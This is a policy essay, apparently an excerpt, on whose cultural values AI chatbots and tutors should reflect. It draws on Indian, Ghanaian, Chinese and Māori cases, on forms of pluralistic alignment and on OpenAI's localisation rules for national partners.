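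Two Indian chatbots are intermediate cases. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how FarmerChat, an app for farmers, uses only the state government's documents in Andhra Pradesh. The state promotes natural farming and does not want the app to encourage chemical use. ASHABot, which helps community health workers, rejects questions about the sex of an unborn baby. Indian law bans revealing it, to prevent parents from aborting girls.

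| Test | NaCCA's curriculum | FarmerChat in Andhra Pradesh | ASHABot | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Through elections, in which pupils cannot vote | Through elections | Through elections | No competitive national elections |
| Exit | Hard for pupils | Other chatbots and advisers | No lawful alternative | The same rules for every public service |
| Basic rights | Supports gender equity | Withholds lawful information | Protects girls | Ban discrimination but restrict political speech |
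| Contestability | Open to public criticism, though the AI strategy gives teachers little part | Possible for farmers who know about the limit | Open to public criticism | Users can report faults but face limits on political criticism |

Consent alone is a poor test. If every user had to agree, a school could not have a compulsory curriculum, because children are too young to consent. If a majority vote is enough, the majority can silence a minority. It is also hard to know how many people in China accept the official values, since the law restricts the criticism that would reveal dissent.

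Being able to switch to another system protects a farmer better than a pupil. The farmer can open another app, but a child usually has to use the AI tutor her school has chosen, and a child who reads only Dagbani may have no alternative. Switching also doesn't help the people who keep using the original system.

A minimum standard of basic rights explains why ASHABot's refusal seems acceptable. It would also stop a tutor from telling a girl that her education matters less than her brother's. Ghana's own 1992 constitution guarantees individual rights, although some critics regard them as a Western export. But rights don't settle every question. A tutor could give only the government's side of a dispute over a new dam without clearly violating anyone's rights.

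The Chinese measures differ most clearly from an ordinary curriculum in how freely people can contest them. The Chinese standard is public and requires companies to accept complaints, but the law bans some of the arguments that people might use against the required values. In Ghana, a teacher can publicly say that NaCCA is wrong about the family, even if she has no formal way to change the tutor.

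Democratic governments can also fail the test. A farmer in Andhra Pradesh who does not know that FarmerChat leaves out chemical treatments has no reason to object. FarmerChat could add one line to the end of its reply stating that the advice follows state policy and that other treatments exist.

The most useful test seems to combine contestability with basic rights, and developers can apply it to one instruction at a time. For example, an instruction to speak respectfully about elders passes easily if the tutor will also explain, when a pupil asks, why some people think too much deference harms children, but an instruction never to mention that disagreement fails.

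### One question in three pluralistic forms

A developer can reduce the number of disputed choices by building a system that reflects more than one set of values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), described three ways to do this. The tutor would respond differently under each when asked who should inherit the father's house. It should always explain the law correctly, though, because what the law requires is a matter of fact.

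An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. The tutor might explain that some Akan families think the mother's side has a claim because it raised and supported the man. Others think his wife and children should come first because they lived with him and may have helped pay for the house. Some prefer to divide the house.

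A steerable model answers from whatever perspective someone selects. If the teacher asks for the case an Akan elder might make, the tutor argues for the mother's side. The teacher can then ask it to argue for the widow. Cultural prompting depends on this ability, but prompts that name a country often steer models badly.

A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. If 60% of the population favour the widow and children, 30% favour a division and 10% favour the mother's side, then about 60 of every 100 replies to pupils should favour the widow and children. A pupil who asks once gets an opinion picked at random, with common opinions more likely to come up. The model would be more useful to a teacher who wanted 30 realistic opinions for a class debate.

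Sorensen and colleagues also reported evidence that the usual training of AI assistants can reduce distributional pluralism. This fits the later finding that models give a population's most common answer too often.

Someone still has to make a decision in each form. For an Overton reply, the developer must decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. A steerable tutor could take its perspective from the pupil, the teacher or the ministry, and they might disagree. For a distributional model, somebody has to choose the population. Suppose 70% of a country's people live in the south, where 80% favour one answer, and 30% live in the north, where 20% do. The national share is

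0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A tutor whose answers matched the nation's perfectly would give northern pupils that answer 62% of the time, about three times as often as their neighbours would.

For contested questions in school, the Overton form probably needs the least agreement beforehand, because people can accept that a view deserves a mention without sharing it. But its replies are long, and it suits a lesson on inheritance better than a request for help from a child whose uncle has just seized her home.

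### What OpenAI lets its partners change

A government that uses a foreign model must also follow the supplier's rules. OpenAI runs a programme for national partners, OpenAI for Countries, with a goal of ten projects in its first phase. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia of a version of ChatGPT for students that includes the local curriculum and teaching methods.

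Some of the company's limits apply to every use of its models, including use by governments. It says it will not allow persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or the erosion of participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change a reply's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected reply what kind of information is missing and why, and must also identify any information it has added.

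Such notices would make local rules much easier to contest, and a similar one would solve the problem with FarmerChat. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own products, not those that other organisations build with its models. GenAITEd Ghana's designers could choose to follow the same practice.

Tone is also hard to separate from facts. A lesson with ten sentences on Akan inheritance and one on the law could leave pupils with the wrong idea of their rights, even if it contained no errors. OpenAI would have to judge whether that changed the balance of facts, which would give the company some authority over a partner's curriculum. It could use that authority to protect pupils from a repressive government, but also to overrule a democratic one.

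A reported project in the United Arab Emirates could test the policy. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing the news site Semafor, describes a plan to train ChatGPT further in the local Arabic dialect, with content restrictions that fit Emirati law and values. One person involved said the local version should "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". If that line affected which facts the chatbot presented, it would conflict with OpenAI's published rule. The standard ChatGPT would remain available, with notices where the law restricted a reply, so adults would have some way to avoid the local version.

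### When the user says nothing

Supplying values through prompts lets each teacher decide for her own class, but only on the points she mentions, so the dispute over built-in values remains. Suppose a lesson on the family involves 20 choices, such as who appears in the examples, who earns the money and whether the children speak first. If the teacher's prompt covers four of them, the model's defaults determine the other 16, and those defaults come largely from the vendor's training.

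OpenAI is wary of this kind of power. It says that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to follow a teacher's instructions, but it does not help when she has given none. The model still has to answer the girl who asks whether to leave school, and in Jeripity Venkata's tests the usual advice was more individualist than local survey answers.

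Proponents of prompting can reply that a teacher can correct any default she notices. However, her authority also has limits. She is choosing for a whole class, and parents can read the national curriculum more easily than her prompt. A teacher from Accra might also hold views about marriage that few families in a northern village share.

Somebody has to set the defaults that users don't change, and a public body has a better claim to do so than the vendor.

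### Sharing the decision

Communities can claim some of this authority by controlling their data. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that collected recordings for speech recognition, wrote a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori word for guardianship. Anyone who uses the recordings must do so in a way that fits Māori customs, protocols and values. Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains that the broadcaster wanted to stop foreign companies from building products with the data and selling them back to Māori.

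Chatham House expects AI built by communities to do better than global systems on local questions, but this advantage may not last. PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, trained its own Swahili model, and commercial models eventually outperformed it. A community can use a licence to control its data without having to build a better model than the commercial ones. Gurune speakers, for example, could control the use of their recordings and still choose a foreign model for their schools.

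To license its data, a community would first need an organisation that could speak for it, and that organisation's leaders might not represent everyone. A council of elders could be excellent at preserving a language's proverbs but less reliable in judging what an AI tutor should tell girls about marriage. A data licence also has little effect on the values a model learned from other data.

Adedeji, Tchakounté and Yusuff (2026), in *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum*, propose a framework for teaching African pupils about AI. The first of its six principles is "local agency", meaning pupils, teachers and communities help design the teaching instead of receiving it from abroad. Older pupils would do projects with community partners and study how AI can reproduce colonial relations, which would prepare them to challenge the tools their schools use.

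The framework also reinterprets common principles of AI ethics through Ubuntu, an African philosophy that defines people by their relations with others. Accountability becomes shared among pupils, teachers, families and community leaders. Transparency includes giving explanations in pupils' own languages. Privacy extends to families and communities as well as individuals.

That last change could cause conflict. If a girl asks a tutor about avoiding an early marriage, her family might claim a stake in the conversation, but her safety could depend on keeping it from them. "Ubuntu" is also a word from southern Africa, so a framework for the whole continent based on it could seem foreign in Tamale. Adedeji and colleagues present the framework as a hypothesis. They have no classroom data yet, but plan to consult experts, survey teachers and run pilots in several countries.

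Varuvel Dennison and colleagues interviewed 17 developers and domain experts, such as specialists in farming or education, from eight AI projects in seven countries. They concluded that developers and local experts should work as equal partners from the first design to daily use. In one project, for instance, experts noticed that a veterinary chatbot called VetBot gave treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs, because the Tamil words are similar.

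In Shiksha Copilot, Karnataka's lesson-planning tool, experts and teachers share the work of choosing local examples. The experts divided the state into northern, southern and coastal regions, which differ in dialect, food and climate. The system puts examples from several regions into each lesson, and the teacher picks one. A Ghanaian tool could offer millet and cocoa in the same way. It could also include both Akan and Dagomba customs in a lesson on inheritance, but a teacher who picked only one would hide the disagreement between them.

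Working with experts did not ensure that every group had a say. When farmers used too many dialect words for VetBot's prompts to cover, its developers asked them to use standard Tamil. The eight projects checked for errors and obvious dangers, but lacked the time and money to address biases of culture, caste and identity. The researchers did not interview the farmers, mothers or pupils who used the systems, so their views of the partnership are missing. Expertise also does not entitle anyone to choose a community's values, so a linguist who can judge whether a Gurune sentence is correct has no special right to decide whether a Gurune-speaking girl should obey her uncle.

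Shared authority also takes a lot of work. Shiksha Copilot's teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans for each of six grades in every state, or 4,800 per state. They will have to do this again when the curriculum changes. If each of Ghana's 16 regions reviewed the same number, the total would be 76,800. The regions could instead let NaCCA check most lessons once, and themselves review only those on subjects where regional accounts are most likely to differ, such as family, religion and history.
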